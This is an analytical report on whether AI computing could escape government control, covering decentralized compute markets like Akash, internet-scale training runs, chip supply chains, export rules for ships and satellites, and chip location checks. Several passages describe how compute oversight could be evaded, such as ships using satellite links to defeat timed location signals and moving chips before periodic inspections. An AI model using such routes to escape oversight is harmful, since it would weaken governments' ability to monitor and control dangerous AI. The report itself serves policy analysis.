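The Treasury Department sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The sanctions barred Americans from using it, and six of its users sued. The case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, reached the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

On November 26, 2024, the court ruled for the users. The law Treasury relied on lets it block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others from using it. Nobody could keep others from using Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs, so they were not property. Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, and the following month a district judge declared the original listing unlawful.

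The decision covered only the programs that nobody could change, and it did not protect the people who wrote them. Prosecutors had charged Roman Storm, one of the founders, in August 2023. On August 6, 2025, a jury in Manhattan convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors said they wanted to retry him on the other two charges that October.

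In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison.

### What carries over to machines that do work

*Van Loon* would be little help to a compute market. A GPU is plainly property, and its owner can keep others from using it. Akash's software can also be changed. In March 2026 its validators adopted an upgrade that replaced the whole payment system, and the vote on Solana could eventually move the entire market to another blockchain. When a network can change its rules like this, it is hard to argue in court that nobody controls them.

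The law under which the jury convicted Storm is harder to apply to compute networks, because it covers businesses that move money, and the United States has no general license for renting out computers. A prosecutor would need to show that a developer or provider had knowingly helped with some other crime, such as hacking or evading sanctions. Providers who do not know what they are hosting would have a good defense, and confidential computing would make their ignorance more believable.

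Governments could instead require providers to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to do this for foreign customers. In a market with no operator, the task would probably fall to each provider, and a person renting out one gaming computer would struggle to verify a foreign passport.

The Ooki judgment applies most readily to compute networks, because it depended on how people were organized rather than on what their software did. It would be most useful against a network with a common fund, since a court needs assets to seize. Akash has such a fund, the community pool, which held 6.34 million AKT in December 2025. But only a vote of the token holders, or a change to the software that validators run, can move that money.

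### Who can be reached at each layer

Overclock Labs, an American company, leads the development of Akash's software. A court could order it to stop, or to write an update that blocks a particular customer. Stopping the company would slow the network down, but others could continue from the open-source code. An update would take effect only if validators installed it. According to a proposal posted on Polkachu, Overclock Labs' incentive programs had brought more than 1,100 high-end GPUs to the network, and capacity would drop unless the community paid to extend the contracts. Anyone able to cut off those payments could therefore shrink the market considerably.

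Validators can refuse to process an account's transactions. After the Tornado Cash sanctions, many of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks began excluding transactions involving the sanctioned addresses, without a court order. At one point in November 2022, more than three-quarters of new blocks came through companies that did this. The transactions were delayed but still went through because some block producers kept accepting them. To freeze an Akash account completely, governments would need the cooperation of nearly all of its roughly 100 validators, or enough of them to outvote and ignore the rest.

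Moving the market to Solana would change who these validators are, but the move still needs a separate vote, which has no date. Akash expects the whole marketplace to pay only 0.075 Solana tokens a day in network fees, about $7 at November's price. Solana's validators would lose almost nothing by turning Akash away, so they have little reason to resist a government on its behalf. But shutting down Solana to stop Akash would also stop every other business that uses Solana.

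The people who run websites are easier to hold to account. Akash's site takes credit cards, so a card company and a bank have a record of who paid. AkashML, a service that runs open-weight models on the network, sells through OpenRouter, where developers choose among companies that host models. Each of these services has an operator who can close an account the same day. If Akash's website closed, the market would continue because tenants can also place orders with Akash's command-line program, but it would lose customers who only want a convenient service.

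Token exchanges link the market to ordinary money. Providers have to pay for electricity in dollars or euros, so most of them eventually sell their AKT. In most large economies, exchanges must identify their customers and can freeze their accounts. Issuers of some digital currencies can also freeze funds. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at the sanctioned addresses within a day of Treasury sanctioning Tornado Cash.

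Providers are the most exposed because they own the machines. Police can arrive with a warrant, or a court can order the owner to end a lease. If the owner refuses, the data center can cut the power and the internet carrier can disconnect the address. Akash's providers have mostly been data center operators, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, an automated summary of a report by the research firm Messari. Such companies have leases, staff and tax records.

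The market is now trying to recruit people with a powerful graphics card at home, through a program called Homenode. Javed argues that this makes the network resilient, since machines in Seoul and Frankfurt would keep running if an attack destroyed a data center in the Middle East. This is a good argument about physical attacks, but it is less persuasive about government action, because police in South Korea and Germany could use home internet accounts to identify and locate the people running the machines.

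### The job that moves

The harder problem for a government is that a tenant can quickly replace a lost machine. At a hackathon in February 2026, one team built AkashGuard, an AI agent that checks its owner's services every 30 seconds. If one fails, the agent can close the rental, open a new one, accept a bid and wait until the replacement is running, all without human help. If police switched off a machine in one country, the same program might be running in another a few minutes later.

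They could follow it, though, since the new lease would also be on the blockchain. If the tenant kept the same account, anyone could look up the new provider. A tenant could not move at all if nobody offered a suitable machine. For their review *Akash Network*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel asked for a single H200, one of NVIDIA's data center chips, but could not get one or an H100. When they asked for ordinary consumer cards instead, they waited hours for bids.

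To catch a moving program in several countries at once, governments must prepare together, as they have done against criminals. In May 2024, in Operation Endgame, police forces coordinated by Europol took down or disrupted more than 100 servers used to spread malicious software in ten countries, including Ukraine. Such operations take months to plan and require every important host country to agree, so they work better against long-running criminal businesses than against newly rented servers.

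The third premise therefore fails for any single machine, because its own government can stop it. It is partly true for a network. No one government can switch off every provider, but a few could seriously damage the network through the exchanges, the largest validators and the company that brings in the GPUs.

### Payment and the weaknesses of December 2026

Every payment on these markets relies on digital signatures, which prove that the holder of an account's secret key approved a transaction. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on December 5, 2026, announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve signatures that Akash, Solana and Bittensor use. They described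 no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected.

If elliptic-curve signatures turned out to be weak, a thief could forge a tenant's or provider's approval and empty the account. The machines would keep running, but providers would have little reason to keep working for money that thieves could steal. The networks could move to newer signatures, but developers would have to write the update, validators would have to install it, and account holders would have to switch to new keys. No one in an open network can order them to do so quickly.

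### How big the markets are

Akash, the compute market with the best public records, is tiny.

| Akash | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs on offer, average for January–March 2026 | 334 | TokenPost |
| GPUs in use, same period | 84 | TokenPost |
| Active providers, same period | 58 | TokenPost |
| Revenue from leases, same period | $253,250 | TokenPost |
| Spending by tenants in 2025 | $3.15 million | Akash Network |
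| Spending by tenants since launch | about $5 million | Javed |

Even if all 334 GPUs had been H100s, they would have matched little more than one Rubin rack. The summary of Javed's report gives the $5 million as tenants' all-time spending, though one passage reads as if they had spent it in three months. The all-time total is consistent with the other figures, which add up to about $4.8 million for 2024, 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

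An older, undated reading of Akash Network's dashboard showed a larger market, with 73 providers and 427 of 645 GPUs (66 percent) in use. This is close to the utilization of about 70 percent that Akash's founder claims in a conference abstract (Osuri, in *Distributed Computing Architectures as a Solution to AI's Energy Crisis*). By early 2026 the share had fallen to 33.7 percent according to TokenPost, although 84 out of 334 is only 25 percent. Both the GPUs on offer and those in use had fallen by more than half in one quarter. The end of some subsidized contracts may explain part of the drop.

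The rest of the network also depends on subsidies. At the 8 percent annual rate that Valopers showed in December 2025 and the end-of-March token price, Akash would create about $2.6 million worth of new tokens a quarter. That is roughly ten times what tenants paid for computing in the first quarter.

Demand looks stronger for AkashML, which was processing 1.7 billion tokens of text a day on OpenRouter in early 2026, according to Javed, or about 20,000 a second. This is real use by developers who could have chosen an ordinary cloud company, though a single modern rack might handle that volume.

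Less is known about the other networks. TXID News' *Akash Network Pitches the Homenode Thesis, Betting Personal GPUs Will Power AI* (2026) reports that io.net has more than 300,000 "verified" GPUs, but it is unclear how many do paid work. Bittensor's tokens were worth $3.4 billion in March 2026. Its subnets had room for at most about 33,000 participants, each of whom may have one GPU, hundreds or none.

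Akash, which pays for work that customers want, had 84 GPUs busy, but token rewards can attract far more hardware. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) examined Pearl, a network that pays people in tokens for calculations it promotes as useful to AI. Pearl was running on the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs and drawing 112 megawatts, about a tenth of New Carlisle's power. None of the 8,012 mining workers in the study did AI inference. On vast.ai, a rental site, the price of budget GPUs had been steady for six months, then rose 90 percent within two weeks of the release of a popular Pearl mining program, although general demand for AI may have contributed. An open network can evidently attract hundreds of thousands of chips within months if it pays their owners enough.

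## How much AI work scattered computers can do

The fifth premise of the escape argument is that the facility is large enough to matter. For an open network, this depends on what its chips can do together, which differs greatly between training and inference. Training a large model requires constant communication between machines, while inference can be spread across copies of the finished model that run independently.

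### Why training needs machines close together

Training happens in steps. Each chip processes part of a batch of text and calculates how every parameter should change to predict that text better. The chips then combine these corrections, called gradients, and update the model before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips exchange updates several times a second.

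*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the startup Pluralis Research, states that servers in a data center can exchange tens of gigabytes a second. A home connection is thousands of times slower.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an example based on DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, one full set of corrections is about 2.7 terabytes. A typical home connection, uploading 60 megabits a second, would take about four days to send it and another four to receive the combined result at the same speed. Training the model took about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

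Breakdowns also do more damage when every machine has to wait for the others. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy using spare machines. On an open network, where people switch their computers off whenever they like, a run that stopped for every departure would make little progress.

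### Training with fewer and smaller exchanges

Most training over the internet descends from a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, published at Google DeepMind. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps on its own data. Each site then shares only the total change, and the sites average these changes to produce a new common model:

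new model = old model − α × average of (old model − each site's model)

Here α sets how far the common model moves. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous round's movement. With eight sites, the method performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows, because copies of the model that train separately drift apart. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. Extending the trend suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data center to get the same result, but this extrapolates far beyond eight sites.

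Sites can also compress what they send. The software used to train the model Covenant-72B over the Bittensor network divides most of each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 to record its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The software adds whatever it left out to the next update, so it eventually sends small changes too.

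In the DeepSeek example, that compression would cut one exchange from eight days to about 80 minutes. If the sites also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, as Covenant-72B did, the total time would fall from 5,000 years to about 15 months. But every participant in this scheme needs enough memory for the whole model, and no home computer could hold the DeepSeek model.

Pluralis Research instead divides the model among participants. Each holds a few layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the result to someone holding the next layers. The company compresses these messages about a hundredfold, and its software reroutes work when machines leave.

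### Models trained over the internet

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. For ordinary language models, this is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 sites with 112 H100s | approved participants |
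| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | about 4.8 × 10²³ | 17 at a time on average, each with at least 8 B200s | anyone with the hardware, but software chose whose work counted |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | about 60 at a time, mostly with consumer GPUs | anyone whom a central service admitted |

Prime Intellect, an American startup, trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging updates. Training Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, took more compute, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but was also limited to participants on an approved list.

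The largest of these models, Covenant-72B, came from a much more open process (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone could register on a Bittensor subnet and submit updates in return for tokens. A validator tested samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model and chose up to 20 for each round. In an average round, about 24 participants submitted updates and 17 had theirs accepted. At least 70 contributed over the whole run.

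The hardware requirement excluded almost everybody, because eight B200s (NVIDIA data center chips from the generation before Rubin) cost several hundred thousand dollars. The participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company. A court order to Cloudflare could have interrupted the run, although the participants could have switched to another storage company.

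Lidin and colleagues report that the exchanges took only 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of training, with each site's downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. That looks too fast, because an update compressed 146 times would be about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at the stated limit would take ten minutes. The figures fit if the limit was 500 megabytes a second, which is eight times as fast and beyond most home connections.

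In 2026, the finished model was only roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against Llama's 65.6, but did worse on some tests of common sense. It had trained on about half as much text as Llama, so training over the internet did not obviously ruin the result.

Pluralis-8B is better evidence of what ordinary people's computers can do. Contributors supplied 330 machines over 40 days, and more than half had an RTX 4090 or 5090, both gaming cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The run processed text 63 percent as fast as a comparable data center run, per unit of rated computing power.

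A program called the Authorizer controlled who could join the run, although Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless. It checked each computer, assigned it a part of the model and issued a pass that expired unless Pluralis renewed it. The Authorizer received 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of those addresses. It refused the rest mostly because the run was full, so a lack of volunteers did not limit the run at this size.

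The company also supplied much of the hardware. Its machines ran the first and last parts of the model, and those machines provided 30 percent of the total rated computing power. The company kept four more machines on each of the five middle parts. All the machines together were rated at about the same computing power as 40 H100s, or a seventh of one Rubin rack.

Pluralis hopes nobody will be able to copy a model trained this way, because no participant holds all of it. That would let the contributors sell access to the model and share the income. In this run, though, the company's services saved the model to cloud storage every 500 steps, so Pluralis could presumably reassemble it.

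Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, because much of it is inference. Anyone could contribute a machine to *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect's 32-billion-parameter model from 2025. The contributors' machines generated attempts at problems, and a smaller group of machines used the scored attempts to improve the model. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines and estimates that generating the attempts took four times as much computing as the training itself.

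INTELLECT-2 started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The open network improved an existing model, which is much easier than building one. Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting, which suggests that even a company committed to scattered computing found a data center more practical.

### The gap to frontier models

Most developers no longer publish their training compute, so any comparison with the frontier in late 2026 gives a range.

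| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Marin's 535-billion-parameter model | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | below 10²⁶ | up to about 210 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,000 |
| Mythos, by one researcher's guess | about 10²⁷ | about 2,100 |

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported the figure for Claude, which Anthropic disclosed in early December. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The Mythos figure is speculation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. The largest open run used between about a 200th and a 2,000th of the compute used to train these models.

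Marin is a useful comparison because it is also an open project, whose code and training logs anyone can inspect. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that the run would use computing donated by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. At its planned size, the run would use about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B, so a single donation could support more training than the largest open network had managed.

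### How far training over the internet could grow

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that slow connections would probably not prevent much larger training runs over the internet, because developers had not yet combined all the available ways to reduce communication. It expected the main obstacle to be assembling enough chips. The largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

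Epoch AI looked at how large other open networks had become to judge whether that growth could last. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers for protein research, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4 but too little to train a frontier model even in 2025.

The optimistic comparison was with Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a gigawatt AI campus capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. Bitcoin shows how much hardware a token can pay for, but its mining machines cannot train AI models, so a network would have to buy different chips or attract people who own them.

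The world has enough chips. Epoch AI estimated the total at 15.7 million H100 equivalents, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that five of the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. But most of the remaining chips already have owners with other uses for them, and idle chips scattered among thousands of companies are hard to gather for one project.

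Overall, it estimated that open training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that the rapid growth might last three to six years. It forecast that they would probably not reach the frontier this decade. They might still produce larger open-weight models that trail the frontier models.

Epoch AI put the network training Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center, but this figure seems too high. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply about 8 × 10¹⁶, which would be nearly 4,000 times less than a frontier data center. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's estimate that the largest networks would have to grow about 30-fold to match Folding@home.

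The 2026 runs in the table also did not continue the 20-fold trend. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs completed by the time it wrote had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B falls within that range and Pluralis-8B below it. Two runs are too few to prove that growth has stopped, and Pluralis excluded most data center chips to show that it could manage without them.

People with money in decentralized AI are more hopeful. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, argued that the usual picture of a US-China contest misses a third competitor that is closing in. Jesus Rodriguez of Sentora, by contrast, told The Defiant that the gap had widened. Pluralis Research, in *Decentralized Training Looms*, sees "no core technical blocker". Epoch AI largely agrees about the technology, so the disagreement is mostly over who would supply the chips and why.

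The frontier companies can use the same techniques. A Google team published a newer version of the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company might spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites. Each site would still be enormous and easy to find, and one company would control them all. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, therefore treats company runs across several data centers separately from community runs over the internet.

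### Running a finished model

A copy of a model on one server can answer questions without contacting any other copy. Twenty servers in twenty countries can therefore serve twenty groups of users, and losing one does not affect the others.

A model runs much faster when all of it fits in one place. BigScience's *Petals*, a volunteer project, splits a model among strangers' computers, and every new token has to pass through all the parts in turn. Petals runs Llama 2 70B at up to 6 tokens a second, which is tolerable for a conversation but slow for an AI agent that has to write and test software.

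Mistral Large 4, a current open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 52 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed, according to Gölge (2026) in *Machine Learns*. Storing the model at one byte per parameter takes a terabyte. With a quarter more for the text it is processing, each copy needs about 1.25 terabytes of fast memory, which requires 16 H100 GPUs or one server with eight newer B200s.

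| Hardware | GPUs | Copies of a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Akash, GPUs in use in early 2026 | 84 | about 5 |
| Akash, all GPUs on offer | 334 | about 20 |
| One Rubin rack | 72 | about 16 |
| A 100-megawatt Rubin site | 40,000 | about 9,000 |

The Akash estimates are high because they count every GPU as an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Many of the cards are smaller, and the average provider offered fewer than six GPUs, so only the larger providers could have hosted a copy. Pearl's network was far larger, but it drew only about 350 watts for each GPU equivalent, which is typical of gaming cards, and most of those can hold only much smaller models.

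Each copy can work on many tasks at once. If a Rubin rack produced 100,000 tokens a second and each agent wrote 50 a second, the rack could run about 2,000 agents. If Akash's entire supply were H100s, it might run a similar number. That would be a large workforce for a small organization, but tiny compared with the number of agents that could soon exist worldwide. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion if they ran on cheap models.

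Those agents would not be far behind the best available. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the top open-weight model trailed closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity ability. If that lag holds, around the turn of the year open-weight models should reach the level Fable 5 had at its June release.

### What the capacity is good for

If enough owners of expensive servers cooperated for months, an open computing market in late 2026 could train a model roughly comparable to a good one from 2023, but not a frontier model. Adapting an open-weight model is more realistic, because a small adaptation may need only a few servers and reinforcement learning can use many scattered ones.

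The fifth premise holds best for inference. A market the size of Akash could keep a model available to people whose government had banned it, or support a criminal group's fraud and hacking. But it has far too little computing power to serve a large country's ordinary demand for AI or match a leading laboratory's research effort.

This difference matters for rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute, which are easiest to enforce while powerful models need large, visible data centers. Epoch AI points out that training over the internet sets a lower limit on the size of the models that this kind of enforcement can control. Covenant-72B used at most a few hundred chips across all its sites, so a rule aimed at large campuses would have missed it. The run was hardly secret, though, because a project that recruits strangers has to advertise, and its organizers recorded participation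 on a public blockchain.

Better training methods could make that limit less useful faster than the networks grow. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since unmonitored computers might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models and that the strongest may have needed more. He guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods could reproduce it with 10²⁶. The lower figure would still be about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B used.

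A limit on training also doesn't restrict the use of models that people have already downloaded. To do that, governments would have to control inference, which takes far less hardware in any one place than training does, or persuade developers beforehand not to release the most dangerous models.

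## AI chips: the supply no offshore venture makes for itself

A few servers are enough to run a downloaded model, but their operator has to get the chips from someone else. A barge can carry fuel and a satellite can generate electricity, but their operators can't make processors, and neither can people who rent out their gaming computers. Chips are therefore the hardest test of the escape argument's fourth premise, that a facility can keep running without things that states control.

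### Who makes the chips

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of where AI chips are located, describes the supply chain as very concentrated in ownership and geography. NVIDIA leads in design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates fabrication, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. Memory and packaging are nearly as concentrated.

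| Step | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design | NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging (joining processor and memory) | mainly TSMC | Taiwan |

Industry estimates have usually put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90%. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips but pay TSMC to make them, so a buyer who avoids NVIDIA still depends on Taiwan. A government that controls any one of these steps can hold up the supply of new chips, but it has much less control over chips that customers already own.

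### How long a fleet would last without replacements

Chips stay useful for longer than the pace of new releases suggests. Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six large cloud companies in October 2023 and found 101 cloud regions (groups of data centers) that offered GPUs. NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, was available in 81 of them, the newer A100 in 48 and the H100 in nine. American export controls kept newer chips out of China, but 62 of the 81 regions with V100s were in other countries. The survey shows that customers still wanted a six-year-old design, but it did not record how old each chip was.

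Failures reduce a fleet gradually. If a fraction f of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)ᵗ. The table compares Forethought's assumed failure rate of 9 percent a year with a lower and a higher rate.

| Chips failing each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
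| 9% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3 years |

A real fleet would not follow these curves exactly, because many faulty parts fail early and others wear out late. At 9 percent, about 45 spare chips for every 100 in use could keep the fleet at full strength for five years, if the spares did not fail in storage. Someone would have to install them, however, which is possible on a crewed ship but not on today's satellites or Panthalassa's unmanned nodes.

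The fleet would be too small for frontier training long before it wore out. If the computing power used in frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, a fleet just large enough for one run today would have a twenty-fifth of what one needed two years later, even if none of its chips failed.

Inference would last much longer, so a cutoff would be slow to affect an owner who only wants to keep a model running. After ten years at a 9 percent annual failure rate, 28 of the 72 chips in a Rubin rack would still work. That is enough to hold six of the rack's original 16 copies of a trillion-parameter model, if its power, cooling and connections survived too. The owner could also download better models, since a ban on chip sales doesn't block software downloads.

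### Ships and satellites as export destinations

American export rules cover chips made in the United States and many made in Taiwan, because American technology goes into both. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules and decides which exports need a license.

Launching an advanced chip into space is not an export. BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* exempts the launch of any "spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space". eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, part of the separate rules for military technology, contains a similar exemption that was still in force in June 2026. SpaceX therefore needs no export license merely to launch NVIDIA chips from Florida. Shipping a satellite carrying those chips to a launch site in India would be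 an export, because the satellite would enter another country before launch.

Transferring a satellite can also be an export, even if it is already in orbit. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers transfers of a satellite's registration, control or ownership by a person in the United States. If the spacecraft services or assembles other spacecraft, a transfer to a person in, or a national of, any other country is an export. Transfers of other spacecraft covered by the rules are exports only if the recipient is in, or a national of, a Country Group D:5 country. These countries, which include China and Russia, are under American arms embargoes. CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 734.13*, checked in February 2026, has the same wording.

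An ordinary computing satellite would normally belong to the second category. An American company could sell one to a Swiss buyer without making an export under this provision, but a sale to a Chinese buyer would be an export.

Ships have no general exemption like the one for launches. Section 734.13 covers taking an item out of the United States "in any manner", so taking chips to the high seas on a foreign-flagged ship is an export. A separate exception covers equipment that a ship needs to operate, but it would be hard to argue that a hold full of AI servers qualifies.

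It is hard to say which country the chips are going to if the ship never reaches one. The closest published answer is an October 2024 rule on rocket launch platforms in international waters. According to the legal summary *Commerce and State Modernize US Space Related Export Controls*, BIS treats a shipment to such a platform as an export to the country that owns or controls it, or on whose behalf it operates, so the platform's flag does not determine the destination.

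If BIS applied the same approach to floating data centers, a ship registered in Panama but controlled from Shanghai would count as a Chinese destination, so its owner would gain little by changing flags. The 2024 rule covers only launch platforms, but American controls on advanced chips already depend partly on where a buyer's parent company is based, so BIS would have a precedent.

### Location checks and remote access in December 2026

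Congress had not made location checks law by December 5, 2026, but it was close. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Senator Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

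One of the three, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department make companies track the advanced AI chips they send abroad, by checking the chips' locations or monitoring inventories. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that a House committee approved in March. That version would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including inspections and timed signals. Rehman objects that inspections need only be "periodic", which gives owners time to move chips before an inspector arrives. A ship carrying chips could return to the expected port in time for an inspection.

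A failed check would give investigators a lead, but the government would still have to find and stop the machine, because the bill would not make a chip shut off in the wrong place. The bill's text says it does not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", as quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But NVIDIA told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said NVIDIA never put this in writing.

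NVIDIA itself has since weakened the industry's objection. On November 30 it announced that neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

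Remote access is a separate problem because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it. A Commerce Department rule on such access took effect on November 19, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026). Martin describes the rule as covering Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, but NVIDIA plans to apply it to GPU servers worldwide. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, also covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. For a satellite, remote-access rules matter more than export licenses, since launching it requires no export license and its customers can be anywhere.

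### What a location check would show at sea, in orbit and at home

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five ways to check for diverted AI chips. Only physical inspections and timed signals met its standards, one of its researchers says in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

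In a timed check, a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip must be within this distance of the server:

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server after one millisecond must be within 150 kilometers of it. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the check can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early think-tank proposal, argues that this makes the method much harder to fool than GPS, though less precise. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

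That is accurate enough for a data center on a barge with a fiber connection to shore. If the barge left, the replies would slow down or stop. The check is far less useful for a vessel that communicates by satellite. A reply after 30 milliseconds, typical of a good satellite connection, could come from anywhere within 4,500 kilometers. In the middle of the Indian Ocean, where one test found a delay of more than half a second, the limit would be about 75,000 kilometers, nearly twice the Earth's circumference, so the check would not narrow down the vessel's location at all.

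A timed signal adds little for a satellite because governments already track satellites by radar, and one in low orbit travels 20 miles in about four seconds. The signal could still expose a false claim that a chip is in orbit. A chip 500 kilometers up needs at least 3.3 milliseconds to answer a server on the ground, so a faster reply would prove that the chip was not in orbit. A timed signal cannot show who controls the satellite, which is what matters under the export rule on transfers.

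Timed signals are better at locating a home computer with a fast cable connection, but its location reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. In a permissionless market, even the GPU's owner may not know who is using it. The Chip Security Act would apply only to chips that cross a border or change hands abroad, so a graphics card bought and used in Ohio would never need a location check.

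### Other ways to get chips

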